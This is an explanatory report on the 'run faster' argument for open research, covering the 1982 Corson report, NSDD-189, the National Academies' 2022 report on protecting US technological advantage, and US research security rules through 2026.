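# The National Academies' 2022 report "Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage" and the "run faster" argument

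## What does "run faster" mean, and where did the idea come from?

The "run faster" argument holds that a country that leads in technology is safer when it out-innovates its rivals than when it restricts what they can learn or buy, because restrictions slow the leader's own scientists and companies while rivals obtain or rediscover much of the knowledge anyway. American officials, scientists and exporters have disputed this since the Cold War. The classic statement of the argument is *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a report by the National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the US government on science. It is usually called the Corson report after its chair, the physicist Dale Corson, and his panel had the Soviet Union in mind. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022), by a different committee, applies similar reasoning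 to a world in which the United States no longer dominates research and its main competitor is China.

### The tools of control

The US government has several ways to keep technical knowledge from foreigners. The strictest is classification, in which officials mark information as secret and only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. The National Academies explained in 2022 that, with rare exceptions, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It therefore normally can't classify a professor's privately funded paper. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which US law treats as secret from the moment it is created.

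Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical data to certain countries or users, even if the information is unclassified. The Commerce Department's rules mostly cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's rules cover arms. Controls can apply even when the data stays in the country. If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats the conversation as a "deemed export", and the employer may need a licence.

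Fundamental research is largely exempt from these rules, so publishing it generally requires no export licence. Lawyers call this exemption the fundamental research exclusion. The term "fundamental research" covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, which would normally include a university paper on the physics of silicon. It does not cover classified work or proprietary work, such as a chipmaker's private recipe for etching silicon.

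### The alarm over Soviet acquisition

During the détente of the 1970s, the United States sold the Soviet Union a good deal of dual-use technology, including computer hardware and machinery for grinding ball bearings, in the hope that trade would restrain Soviet conduct abroad. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, Wallerstein's appendix to the Corson report, traces how attitudes towards this trade changed. A Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that the government should worry less about finished products and more about design and manufacturing know-how. That shifted attention towards people and conversations. In February 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government told the organisers of a conference on bubble memory, a magnetic form of computer storage, that they needed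 an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries. In late 1981, the State Department asked four universities to restrict a visiting Soviet robotics expert, N. V. Umnov, to theoretical work. Stanford refused to receive him on those terms.

By 1982, U.S. officials were publicly warning about Soviet acquisition of Western technology. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" for patents, blueprints and know-how. The CIA, which published a report on the subject that April, called the problem "one of the most complex and urgent issues facing the Free World". The Congressional Research Service (1982) included the report in an information pack in July. The concern reflected a real change. Weapons depended more and more on electronics and lasers, and commercial money paid for much of the research in those fields, so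 the government could no longer rely on classification to contain that research.

The dispute reached a crisis in August 1982 at an optics conference in San Diego. Days before it opened, the Defense Department warned speakers that their unclassified papers might breach export rules or their contracts. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 scheduled papers, according to the National Academies, although Corson later wrote that many would probably still appear in the published proceedings.

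### What the Corson panel found

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored the Academies' study. The 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former under secretary of defense and four executives of high-technology companies, according to *What price security?*, Corson's 1983 account in the magazine *Physics Today*. All 19 members held security clearances, six of them at the highest level, and their conclusions were unanimous.

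The National Academies panel agreed with the government that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a large scale and that a significant part of the loss had damaged national security, but disagreed about how the technology was getting out. Intelligence officials had testified that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations used both open and covert means to collect about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union acquired. Legal purchases and publications made up much of the rest. The panel reported that only "a small percentage" of the total came from communication involving scientists and students. Among the cases of serious loss it examined, it found no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication.

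The panel itself called the evidence for this finding incomplete and anecdotal. To prove damage, an analyst would have to follow a piece of information from an American laboratory to the Soviet Union, then into Soviet technology, then into a stronger weapon. The intelligence agencies knew a lot about Soviet attempts to collect information but much less about what happened afterwards, and their joint committee on the subject had received its task only in late 1981. The evidence was stronger for the panel's comparison, which found that less leaked through universities than through equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. A later study by the National Academies likewise named espionage, the diversion of goods to unapproved users and legal sales as the three primary channels.

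On university campuses, the panel worried more about hands-on learning than about publication. Scientific papers rarely contain the practical steps that turn a principle into a working product, but a visitor can learn those steps by working in a microelectronics laboratory for months. The panel expected this risk to grow as university research moved closer to manufacturing.

### Security by accomplishment

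The panel wrote that proponents of tighter controls wanted security through secrecy. The panel's alternative was "security by accomplishment," in which the country would rely on staying ahead, helped by open communication.

Half of the case is that restrictions would harm research at home. Researchers who cannot read each other's work lose feedback and discover errors later. Good scientists and students avoid fields in which they cannot publish freely, so restrictions would drain talent from the areas that matter most to the military. The panel's main economic example was the transistor. It argued that the free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s gave the American electronics and computer industries an extraordinary stimulus and led to their superiority. This is a single favourable example, and the panel did not compare it with a technology that the government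 had restricted. It also did not measure how much a given control would slow research.

The other half of the argument concerns what controls can achieve abroad. The United States monopolized only a fraction of technology, and the Soviet Union could turn to other suppliers. Allies coordinated their export controls through a voluntary committee, CoCom, but enforced them unevenly, and Sweden and Switzerland did not belong to it. Secrets also lose value once a rival knows that something can be done. Trained physicists learned much about the nature of the atomic bomb from its use, even without the spies. Looking back at the whole Cold War in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno also conclude that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. However, a control that fails to keep a technology from a rival may still delay the rival in getting it, which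 helps a country trying to keep its lead.

The panel accepted that openness would give adversaries some findings. On page 47 it explained that this was tolerable because American institutions could develop new technology "with a speed" that would preserve a "differential advantage" over military adversaries. This is the run-faster idea, though the passage does not use the words "run faster". The argument depended partly on the Soviets being slower, and a footnote expressed an important reservation about that. American industry absorbed new technology better than Soviet industry did, but some observers thought the Soviet military compensated by redesigning its weapons more often. The panel had not been able to explore the point and recommended further study.

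The label "run faster" seems to come from a later dispute, the 1990s debates over exports to China. Alter (2025), in *U.S. Export Controls Across Time*, reviews a 2016 book in which the political scientist Hugo Meijer describes a "Run Faster" coalition in those debates and its opponents, the "Control Hawks". In related work based on 170 interviews, Meijer found that as the United States lost its ability to control the spread of defence-related technology, more American policy actors rethought the balance between security and trade. Corson's panel had defended open university research and left hard questions about multinational companies to others, but by the 1990s the argument had widened to what American firms could sell.

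Nor did the panel oppose all secrecy. It wanted, in Corson's phrase, "high walls around narrow areas". University research should face no limits on access or communication, it recommended, unless the technology met every one of these tests:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
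- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States is the only source, or the other friendly sources have controls as secure as its own.

Research on monoclonal antibodies, the laboratory-made proteins used in medicine, moved fast but offered no significant military advantage. Aerodynamic design had obvious military importance but changed slowly, so research in both fields stayed open. Parts of microelectronics might meet all four tests.

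The National Academies panel advised the government to consider classifying research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. For the remaining "gray areas," it proposed contract terms that could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in a government-funded project, but not from classrooms or buildings. The terms could also give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, though the university would keep the right to publish. The panel advised against using export controls for gray-area research.

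### Reagan's directive, clause by clause

President Reagan adopted part of this advice on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition leaves out proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. It depends on whether results are usually shared, however sensitive the subject, so a university that accepts limits on publication may lose the exclusion from export controls. Material that a reviewer removes from a paper may also become subject to those controls.

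The directive's central policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control of information from federally funded fundamental research, the agency should classify it openly, under established procedures. The directive omits the Corson report's middle category of contract restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) cites the secrecy scholar Harold Relyea's view that the directive reflected the Corson report only imperfectly.

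Each agency must decide before awarding a grant or contract whether classification is appropriate, so that researchers know the conditions when they accept the money. Agencies must also review their awards periodically for potential classification, so a project that begins in the open can be classified later.

The directive's last sentence forbids any other restriction on the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this exception a loophole. The cover memorandum to cabinet officers stressed that agencies kept their statutory powers over unclassified information, but did not remind them to preserve openness. The directive could not stop Congress from restricting unclassified research, or an agency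 from doing so under a statute such as an export-control law.

It also covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It does not govern the sale of goods or protect research that companies pay for themselves. Later administrations nevertheless kept it. Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in force, and Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, instructed the Defense Department in May 2010 to follow it. The 2022 committee valued it as a statement of principle but judged it too narrow for a more competitive world.

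### When would secrecy win? An illustration

The "run faster" argument depends on how quickly the leader improves and how long its improvements take to reach a rival. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a leader makes 10 improvements a year, each reaches its rival after 2 years, and the rival invents nothing the leader lacks. The rival is then always missing the last two years of improvements, so the gap is 10 × 2 = 20 improvements.

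If the leader switches to secrecy, its output falls to 8 a year because its own researchers learn less from one another, but the rival now takes 3 years to copy its work. The gap grows to 24, so secrecy gives the leader a larger lead than openness does. However, if the rival would make the same discoveries itself within 2.2 years, secrecy delays it by only that long. The gap is then 17.6, which is smaller than the gap under openness.

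| Policy | Improvements a year | Delay in years | Gap in improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Secrecy, rival has to copy | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Secrecy, rival rediscovers | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 |

The break-even delay is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 years. To break even, a policy that reduces the leader's output by a fifth has to lengthen the rival's delay by at least a quarter. This is why Corson's test about other sources matters. If friendly countries with weaker controls already have a technology, American secrecy can add little to the delay.

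The result also depends on how the lead is measured. In years, the lead equals the delay, and secrecy still gives the longer lead in the last case, 2.2 years compared with 2. Measuring in years suits a single decisive capability, such as a code or a radar countermeasure, because the advantage lasts only as long as the rival goes without it. Counting improvements is more useful when military and economic strength comes from many advances that build on one another.

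## What did the 2022 report find and recommend?

Forty years after the Corson report, the National Academies again studied how open American research should be. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced research for the military, and the National Science Foundation requested and paid for the study. The National Academies list three questions for the committee. How should federal agencies limit the openness of science while encouraging people to turn ideas into products? What would remove the obstacles to producing and selling research advances that matter for national security? Which policy changes would put the results of US-funded research to use faster, to the benefit of the United States? The committee had to consider at least synthetic biology (the design of engineered living systems), artificial intelligence and microelectronics, and it added quantum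 computing.

Patrick Gallagher, the chancellor of the University of Pittsburgh, and Susan Gordon, a former principal deputy director of national intelligence, chaired the committee. According to the National Academies, six of its ten final members held university posts and one ran national security programmes at Sandia National Laboratories. None came from a technology company, whereas Corson's panel had included four high-technology executives. Universities bear much of the burden of research restrictions, so this membership may have made the committee more alert to the restrictions' drawbacks. The National Academies briefed Congress on 28 September 2022 and published the report the next day.

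### Why the committee thought the old approach was failing

The committee argued that much military technology used to begin in government programmes and reach civilian markets later, as satellite navigation and the early internet did. The government could then restrict a weapons technology without slowing commercial industry much. The National Academies found that by 2022 this flow had largely reversed. In fields such as AI and synthetic biology, private firms make the early investments, aiming at commercial markets, and the armed forces adopt the results. For example, commercial and university work on self-driving vehicles has shaped the military's own, first for moving supplies and perhaps later for combat. Restricting such a technology therefore affects civilian firms and researchers, often in several countries at once.

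Many new technologies also depend on what the committee called platforms. It defined a platform as a set of integrated technologies, and the institutions and people around them, that is essential for designing, making or using other technologies. Its examples include operating systems, 5G networks, the internet, genome editing, chip fabrication, app stores and overnight delivery. Platforms let people build new products quickly and cheaply. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and cost roughly $3 billion, but by 2022 a single machine could sequence a genome for less than $1,000.

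A government that restricts a platform disrupts everything built on it, including products that its own armed forces and companies need. If it restricts only a dangerous application, a rival can usually reach the same result through the platform. New uses are hard to foresee, so a technology may have spread too widely to control by the time officials notice the danger. In 2018, scientists used gene synthesis to reconstruct the genome of the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. They had no physical access to the virus and violated no national or international regulation.

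The concept of a platform covers both the internet and parcel delivery, which makes it too loose to give officials much help in deciding what to protect. The committee also wavered over whether AI was already a platform or might become one. The argument is strongest against restrictions that apply to every user. A government that cuts off one rival country may leave the platform working for everyone else, although its suppliers lose customers and the rival gains a reason to build its own.

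The committee used quantum computing as a contrasting case. It considered this a more traditional technology with high barriers to entry, to which much of the existing system of controls still applied. In 2021, the Commerce Department had blocked exports of quantum computing technology to eight Chinese companies and laboratories. But in the report's chapter on China, the committee thought such controls might do little to slow the country, given its ambitions and its success in training researchers.

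### Imitation, theft and the cost of rules

In Finding 5, the National Academies concluded that foreign competition increasingly comes from countries that imitate the American research system, and less from the diversion or theft of American technology. These countries fund research, build strong universities and laboratories, and compete for talent. The US share of the world's research spending fell from 69 per cent in 1960 to 30 per cent in 2019. China's research funding has risen 30-fold since 1990. Chinese scientists now publish more articles than American ones, although American papers still attracted more citations overall in 2022.

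These figures show that China can do a great deal of its own research, but not how much of its progress came from that research and how much from technology it acquired abroad. Intelligence officials had given Corson's panel a rough breakdown of Soviet acquisitions by channel, but the 2022 report contains no such estimate for China. The committee described Chinese industrial espionage, hacking, purchases of foreign companies, and demands that foreign firms hand over technology in return for access to the Chinese market. It argued that all this, "while certainly real", was not the greatest threat.

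American restrictions had piled up over decades, and agencies kept enforcing them whether or not they still worked. The National Academies reported that some 70 statutes provide for controls on unclassified information and that programme managers apply the rules differently. These managers have an incentive to add restrictions as a precaution, but none to mark work clearly as open. Many universities lack the computer security they need to handle controlled information. The lists of sensitive technologies are also broad. The Commerce Department proposed 14 categories in 2018, and a White House list of February 2022 had 19, with seven subfields under AI alone. The committee believed China had learned that the United States often responds to Chinese acquisitions with bureaucracy that slows American innovation.

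The committee concluded that the greatest threat was the United States inadvertently weakening its own ability to innovate while other countries kept imitating the practices behind its success. The National Academies wrote that protecting this ability is "vitally more important than protecting specific technologies". Gordon was more cautious in the news release, *Maintaining U.S. Global Leadership in Science and Technology Requires Greater Focus* (Frueh, 2022), calling innovation "at least equally — and perhaps vitally more — important".

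### The four recommendations

**Open research.** The committee asked the president for an executive order confirming that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Within 120 days of the order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would define criteria for open and restricted research environments. An open environment places few limits on who takes part, what they share and what they publish, although research integrity rules still apply. A restricted environment deliberately limits all three. The National Academies wanted a positive definition of openness because a laboratory is currently considered open simply if nobody has restricted it, so researchers have little to cite when an official proposes a new rule.

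Agencies would choose the environment before they award a grant or contract, ideally when they invite proposals. The work would stay open unless whoever wants to restrict it could show a legitimate reason. Suppose an agency plans to fund research on heat-resistant materials that might be useful in missiles. To restrict the project, it would have to explain before the award why the work needs protection. It could then place the project in a government laboratory or a restricted research centre near a campus. The restriction would cover only that grant, not the university's other projects. If the agency chose the open environment, it would knowingly accept the risk that a rival learns from the results. The committee preferred this approach to security clearances for all researchers, restrictions imposed after the work has begun, and limits that a main contractor passes on to its subcontractors.

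**Talent.** The committee made recommendations on talent, although it had not been asked to, because it considered the subject too important to leave out. It recommended that the National Science Foundation lead a study of what develops, attracts and keeps top researchers, and report within 180 days of starting. The Office of Science and Technology Policy would then work with the research agencies and the Departments of State and Homeland Security on a national strategy, for which the committee set no deadline. The United States produces more than 20 per cent of the world's output with about 4 per cent of its people, and the committee thought this could not continue without foreign talent. Most foreign researchers who train in the country stay. Among recent groups who earned doctorates on temporary visas, 70 per cent were still there after five years and 62 per cent after ten. The committee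 suggested, among other things, bringing the number of work visas closer to the number of student visas and making it easier for top researchers to become citizens.

The committee wanted the government to start by identifying who is trying to use a technology against American interests, and how. The government usually starts with a list of critical technologies and restricts access to them. For example, a list might put all of biotechnology under suspicion. Officials who started from a threat might find that a foreign military wants one production method and is trying to buy the company that owns it. Reviewing that investment would then do more good than limiting university biology. The National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinate policy from the White House, would run the process together. For each threat, they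 would write a strategy and a way for agencies to evaluate it, review it on a schedule, and check whether the response was harming American innovation. The process would cover a limited number of important areas and leave agencies' routine protections in place.

The report recommends that the same three councils write a policy framework for platforms. They would decide which platforms are essential to the United States, and companies would help specify features such as security standards. The government would also use trade agreements, regulation and police cooperation to arrange terms of trust with the other countries that share a platform, and it would prepare responses for when something goes wrong. At present no agency has overall responsibility. The Commerce Department alone has separate bureaus for standards, intellectual property, export security, telecommunications and trade, but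 no common strategy for managing risk.

### Restrictions the committee would keep

In Finding 2, the National Academies concluded that some technologies will always need protection, including nuclear weapons, stealth and precision guidance. Military applications of AI and synthetic biology also belong in this group, even where the basic technology does not. The third recommendation includes export controls among the tools the White House should coordinate, along with classification and reviews of foreign investment. Some coverage made the report sound like a case against restriction in general. A Research Professional News headline said that efforts to protect research from foreign countries "are often counterproductive", which the committee did think of many current methods. IEEE-USA InSight, a publication for American engineers, told its readers that the committee would keep some work closed.

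The report's first recommendation repeats the central policy of Reagan's directive, NSDD-189, but the National Academies thought this important principle was no longer enough, because the directive covers only the outputs of research, such as papers and data. It does not address the conditions that produce leadership, including access to foreign talent and laboratories where people can collaborate freely. For example, a government could leave every paper unrestricted and still refuse visas to foreign students who would have contributed to later research.

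The committee called its proposals "entirely consistent" with Reagan's directive, but its restricted environments go beyond the classification on which the directive relies. They can limit participation and publication for commercial as well as security reasons, and the committee did not require the work in them to be classified. The two policies agree only if restricted work stops counting as fundamental research, since nobody expects to publish it freely. In that case, the first recommendation makes room for something like the middle category that Corson's panel had proposed and the directive had left out.

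### Can a country that no longer dominates still "run faster"?

The report's final chapter appears to contradict itself. It opens with a list of outdated assumptions, including that the United States has an overwhelming advantage in new technology and can protect it by "outinnovating" its rivals. A few paragraphs later, the National Academies defend openness by arguing that an innovation leader can "run faster" than its competitors, citing the Corson report.

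The two statements are consistent if the mistake was to take the lead for granted. For decades the United States could make up for almost any weakness in its system by out-innovating the competition. The committee still wanted the country to be first, but thought it would now have to work to stay there. On this reading, though, the case for openness depends on the country being a leader, because the committee made that case for "an innovation leader". In Finding 3 it acknowledged that the old openness was "predicated on" American dominance. It also wrote that the United States might need to "catch up" in some areas, and that many observers believed China already led in quantum communications.

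The earlier numerical example helps show what changes when dominance ends. Suppose the rival now invents too, making 8 improvements a year that differ from the leader's 10, and that under openness each side learns of the other's improvements after 2 years.

| Case | Leader has, rival lacks | Rival has, leader lacks | Leader's net lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival invents nothing, leader open | 10 × 2 = 20 | 0 | 20 |
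| Rival invents, both open | 10 × 2 = 20 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 4 |
| Leader restricts, rival soon rediscovers | 8 × 2.2 = 17.6 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 1.6 |
| Leader restricts, rival has to copy | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 8 |
| Leader open, rival hides its work | 10 × 2 = 20 | 8 × 4 = 32 | −12 |

The leader loses 2.4 improvements under a restriction that barely slows the rival. That is a small part of a lead of 20 but more than half of a lead of 4, which supports the committee's view that only a dominant country can tolerate the side effects of its controls. But a restriction that does slow the rival now doubles the lead. The restriction must still delay the rival by 2.5 years to offset the leader's loss, because the rival's own inventions reduce the lead by the same amount under either policy.

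The loss of dominance is therefore not by itself an argument for openness. The committee's case depends on its other claims, that rivals can now develop similar technologies themselves and that platforms are hard to close off, because both reduce how long a restriction can delay rivals. Restrictions may also harm the leader by slowing its learning from others.

The last row of the table is a harder case for the committee, because a rival that learns from an open leader while hiding its own results can pull ahead even though it invents less. The committee knew that China behaves this way in at least one field. The National Academies noted that China has collected the world's largest database of human genetic information and forbids its export.

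### What the committee left open

The report contains no test for whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its harms. Corson's panel had set four conditions, but the 2022 committee left the criteria to the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The report's third recommendation describes a sensible process, with early warning, coordination and regular review. It doesn't specify how serious a threat must be to justify a control, so two officials could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same project.

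The committee did not measure the harm done by restrictions either. It wrote that broad protection "impedes U.S. advances in science and technology more than it blocks" the spread of technology abroad, but it quantified neither effect. The report cited National Academies studies from 2007 and 2016, which had found that export controls impeded university research in many fields. It did not estimate how many research hours the rules consumed, how many scientists had left because of them, or how long any control had delayed China. The comparison is the judgement of experienced people, and the report has no numbers to rebut someone who expects controls to hold China back by several years.

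The committee also made no specific recommendations for private companies, because its task concerned the federal government and federally funded research. This is a large gap, given the committee's own account of where technology now comes from. An executive order about federal grants does not apply to an AI company or a chip designer that pays for its own research. In Finding 2, the National Academies identified the challenge as protecting sensitive technologies that begin in private research and later become critical to national security. The committee suggested only that the White House process could look for ways to work with companies, and that officials could consult industry before making new rules.

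## Has the United States kept its research open and strong since 2022?

By December 2026 neither President Biden nor President Trump appears to have issued the executive order on open research that the 2022 committee requested, and no national strategy for attracting researchers had followed. Instead, the government expanded its research security measures, which are meant to stop foreign governments from misusing or misappropriating research. The rules at first required scientists to disclose their foreign ties, but in 2026 agencies moved towards forbidding some of those ties. American scientists can still publish most unclassified research, but they have less freedom to choose their partners.

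### The missing order and the missing strategy

Two White House policies resemble the first recommendation. In August 2022, a month before the committee reported, the White House told agencies to make papers from federally funded research free to read. This gives readers access to the results but does not settle who may take part in the research. Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires agencies to favour reproducible and transparent research. It does not define open and restricted environments or require officials to justify a restriction before the award.

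In October 2023, Biden signed an order on AI that directed agencies to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. That August, the Departments of Labor, Commerce and Education published *America's Talent Strategy*, which is mainly about training American workers, whereas the committee had wanted a plan to attract and keep top researchers from anywhere.

### From disclosure to prohibition

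The present system began with National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which Trump signed in January 2021. It required agencies to collect standard information from grant applicants about their foreign jobs, funding and affiliations, and required institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run research security programmes. Under White House guidelines of July 2024, those programmes cover cybersecurity, security on foreign trips, research security training and export control training.

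The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 barred anyone who takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on a federal research award. These programs, typically Chinese, pay scientists in return for something improper, such as handing over intellectual property or concealing the arrangement. The act also made research security training compulsory, and from 2 December 2025 the National Science Foundation required applicants to certify that all senior staff had completed it (NSF, 2025).

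In June 2024 the foundation introduced a case-by-case review called TRUST, starting with quantum projects. Reviewers looked for current ties to organisations on US restricted lists, undisclosed ties, and foreseeable military uses of the research. If a physicist applying for a grant held a post at a listed Chinese university, the foundation could ask for changes to reduce the risk and then fund the work.

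The foundation has since decided that such fixes are not enough. In a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, NSF announced that grant money may no longer pay for research with organisations on restricted lists, or with their employees. Senior researchers on a grant may not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept its research funding, even for unrelated work. Applicants will have to certify compliance when they submit proposals, and a false certification could bring penalties under the False Claims Act, according to the law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026).

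The lists come from seven departments and agencies and include hundreds of Chinese institutions. The journal *Science*, quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, described the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. That may be too broad, because *Many Chinese Universities Blocked*, from the Chinese medical site DXY (2026), found no listing for Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities as whole institutions. Beihang University, which specialises in aerospace, has been on the Commerce Department's list since 2001.

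The foundation planned to start the ban in fiscal 2027, when its new grant guidance takes effect. In November 2026 it withdrew parts of the draft guidance that depended on a separate White House proposal (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). The foundation had justified the ban on its own security grounds, so the ban probably survives.

### Congress and the White House

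Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wanted to go further. His SAFE Research Act would have barred federal grants to researchers with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities", though agency heads could grant waivers. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) warned that the act would have covered the previous five years, so a scientist could lose funding for a collaboration that had been permitted at the time. "Collaboration" could include studying abroad or attending a conference.

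The House attached the bill to its fiscal 2026 defence authorisation, but negotiators left it out of the final version, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*. They also removed a Senate clause that would have barred universities with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with organisations of concern. They extended for a year the limit on Pentagon funding for fundamental research with certain Russian and Chinese institutions, and kept case-by-case waivers. The fiscal 2027 authorisation was still unfinished in mid-October 2026, though the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

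Moolenaar introduced a successor, the SIRA Act, in May 2026. It would write into law a government-wide ban on federally funded collaboration with listed entities. In the Senate text, collaboration includes sharing datasets, jointly supervising students, and any other arrangement an agency head decides to include.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 agencies proposed the broadest rule on 29 May 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), it would prohibit collaborations with covered foreign entities unless there is a compelling interest, and narrow the publication and conference costs that grants may cover. It would also let agencies end a grant that no longer matched their priorities. Congress has barred OMB from finishing the rule until 11 December 2026. AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, warned in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on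 the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that other agencies were already writing parts of it into their own policies.

### Which rules leave publication free?

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on publication | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-33 and the 2024 guidelines | Undisclosed foreign ties | None | Presidential policy, partly backed by statute |
| CHIPS and Science Act | Malign talent programmes | None | Statute |
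| Defence laws for fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Research with listed institutions | None on papers written without them | Statute |
| NSF ban, planned | Listed partners, posts and funding | May prevent some joint papers | Agency policy |
| NIH approval for foreign co-authors | Co-authors | Some papers need prior approval | Agency practice |
| OMB proposal, blocked | Partners and allowable costs | Less grant money for publishing | Draft regulation |

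The disclosure rules fit NSDD-189, Reagan's 1985 directive, fairly comfortably. A chemist who reports a Chinese affiliation can still do the experiment and publish it. The prohibitions fit less well, because choosing a partner is part of conducting research, and the directive bars restrictions on the "conduct" or reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them. The defence laws meet this condition, and the SIRA Act would too. The foundation's letter instead relies on the lists and on the agency's own judgement of risk. The letter's defenders could answer that nobody has a right to a grant and that the ban leaves privately funded work alone, but that argument would allow almost any limit on federally funded research, which the directive covers.

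The lists were also created for other purposes. In *NSF's Ban on Chinese Entities Seriously Damages Scientific Cooperation*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, Hu Dingkun (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department's list governs exports and does not cover published fundamental research, while another of the Pentagon's lists only keeps companies out of military supply chains. Hu has an obvious interest in the dispute, but this account matches the fundamental research exclusion in American export law. The foundation is extending these lists to fundamental research, which the export rules deliberately left open.

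The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, has come closer to restricting publication. DXY, citing *Science*, reported that NIH told some grant holders to seek approval for any paper with an author at a foreign institution, even if all the research was done in the United States. Steptoe noted that the science foundation had not defined "collaboration" and that the ban might cover joint papers.

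### The case for prohibition

The main evidence comes from Moolenaar's committee. Its 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse* counted more than 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese partners. More than half of the papers involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The related awards were worth over $2.5 billion.

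These partnerships can be harmful even when the results are published, because joint work offers the hands-on learning that worried Corson's panel. China also keeps some of its results from foreigners, so the exchange may be lopsided. Disclosure depends on the honesty of people who may have something to hide. Under case-by-case review, officials have to predict military uses, although the 2022 committee itself argued that new uses are hard to foresee. A list is quicker to apply, and it lets officials judge an institution's record instead of guessing at a scientist's loyalty.

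In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships (ABC News, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, 2026). Two months later it announced that all 30 had dealt with their ties to institutions on the Pentagon's own list, through more than 80 "termination-related actions". The Select Committee on the CCP (2026) welcomed the result and urged other agencies to adopt the same standard.

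This evidence establishes that the contact exists, but not how much China gained from it. The $2.5 billion is the value of entire awards, most of which may have had little to do with the Chinese partner, and a count of papers doesn't distinguish sharing an astronomy dataset from passing on knowledge of missile materials. According to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), the 80 actions included precautionary breaks with organisations that were not on the list. Those breaks may have been prudent, or universities may have been giving up harmless work to protect their funding.

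JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government and often hold clearances, studied the problem for the National Science Foundation. *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) agreed that some scientists had hidden foreign commitments and that Chinese institutions had behaved improperly, but found the scale of the problem poorly defined. It recommended treating non-disclosure as a breach of research integrity and reaffirming NSDD-189. In *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), JASON advised the foundation to assess sensitive projects as they arise and to be cautious about limiting access to fundamental research, advice that the 2026 ban goes against.

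### The universities' reply

University groups accept that the threat is real. The Association of American Medical Colleges circulated a statement that acknowledged foreign economic espionage but called the SAFE Research Act "problematically broad as well as duplicative" of existing rules. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) reports that more than 750 scholars signed a letter against the bill. They argue that broad bans stop Americans from learning from a country that now does much of the world's best research, and scare away people the United States needs.

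*Harming Others Without Helping Itself* (Chinese Press, 2026), a Chinese-language retelling of the *Science* report, says the Stanford physicist Peter Michelson warned that the foundation's ban and the OMB rule would only harm American science. That is too strong, since ending a project with a military laboratory could plausibly bring some benefit. Universities also have money at stake. *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (CBS News) cited records showing that they accepted millions of dollars from organisations on US watch lists.

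### Fears and measured effects

The best evidence on the harm done by crackdowns comes from an earlier one. From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for undisclosed ties to China. NIH meanwhile investigated grant holders over foreign links, and more than 100 scientists lost their jobs.

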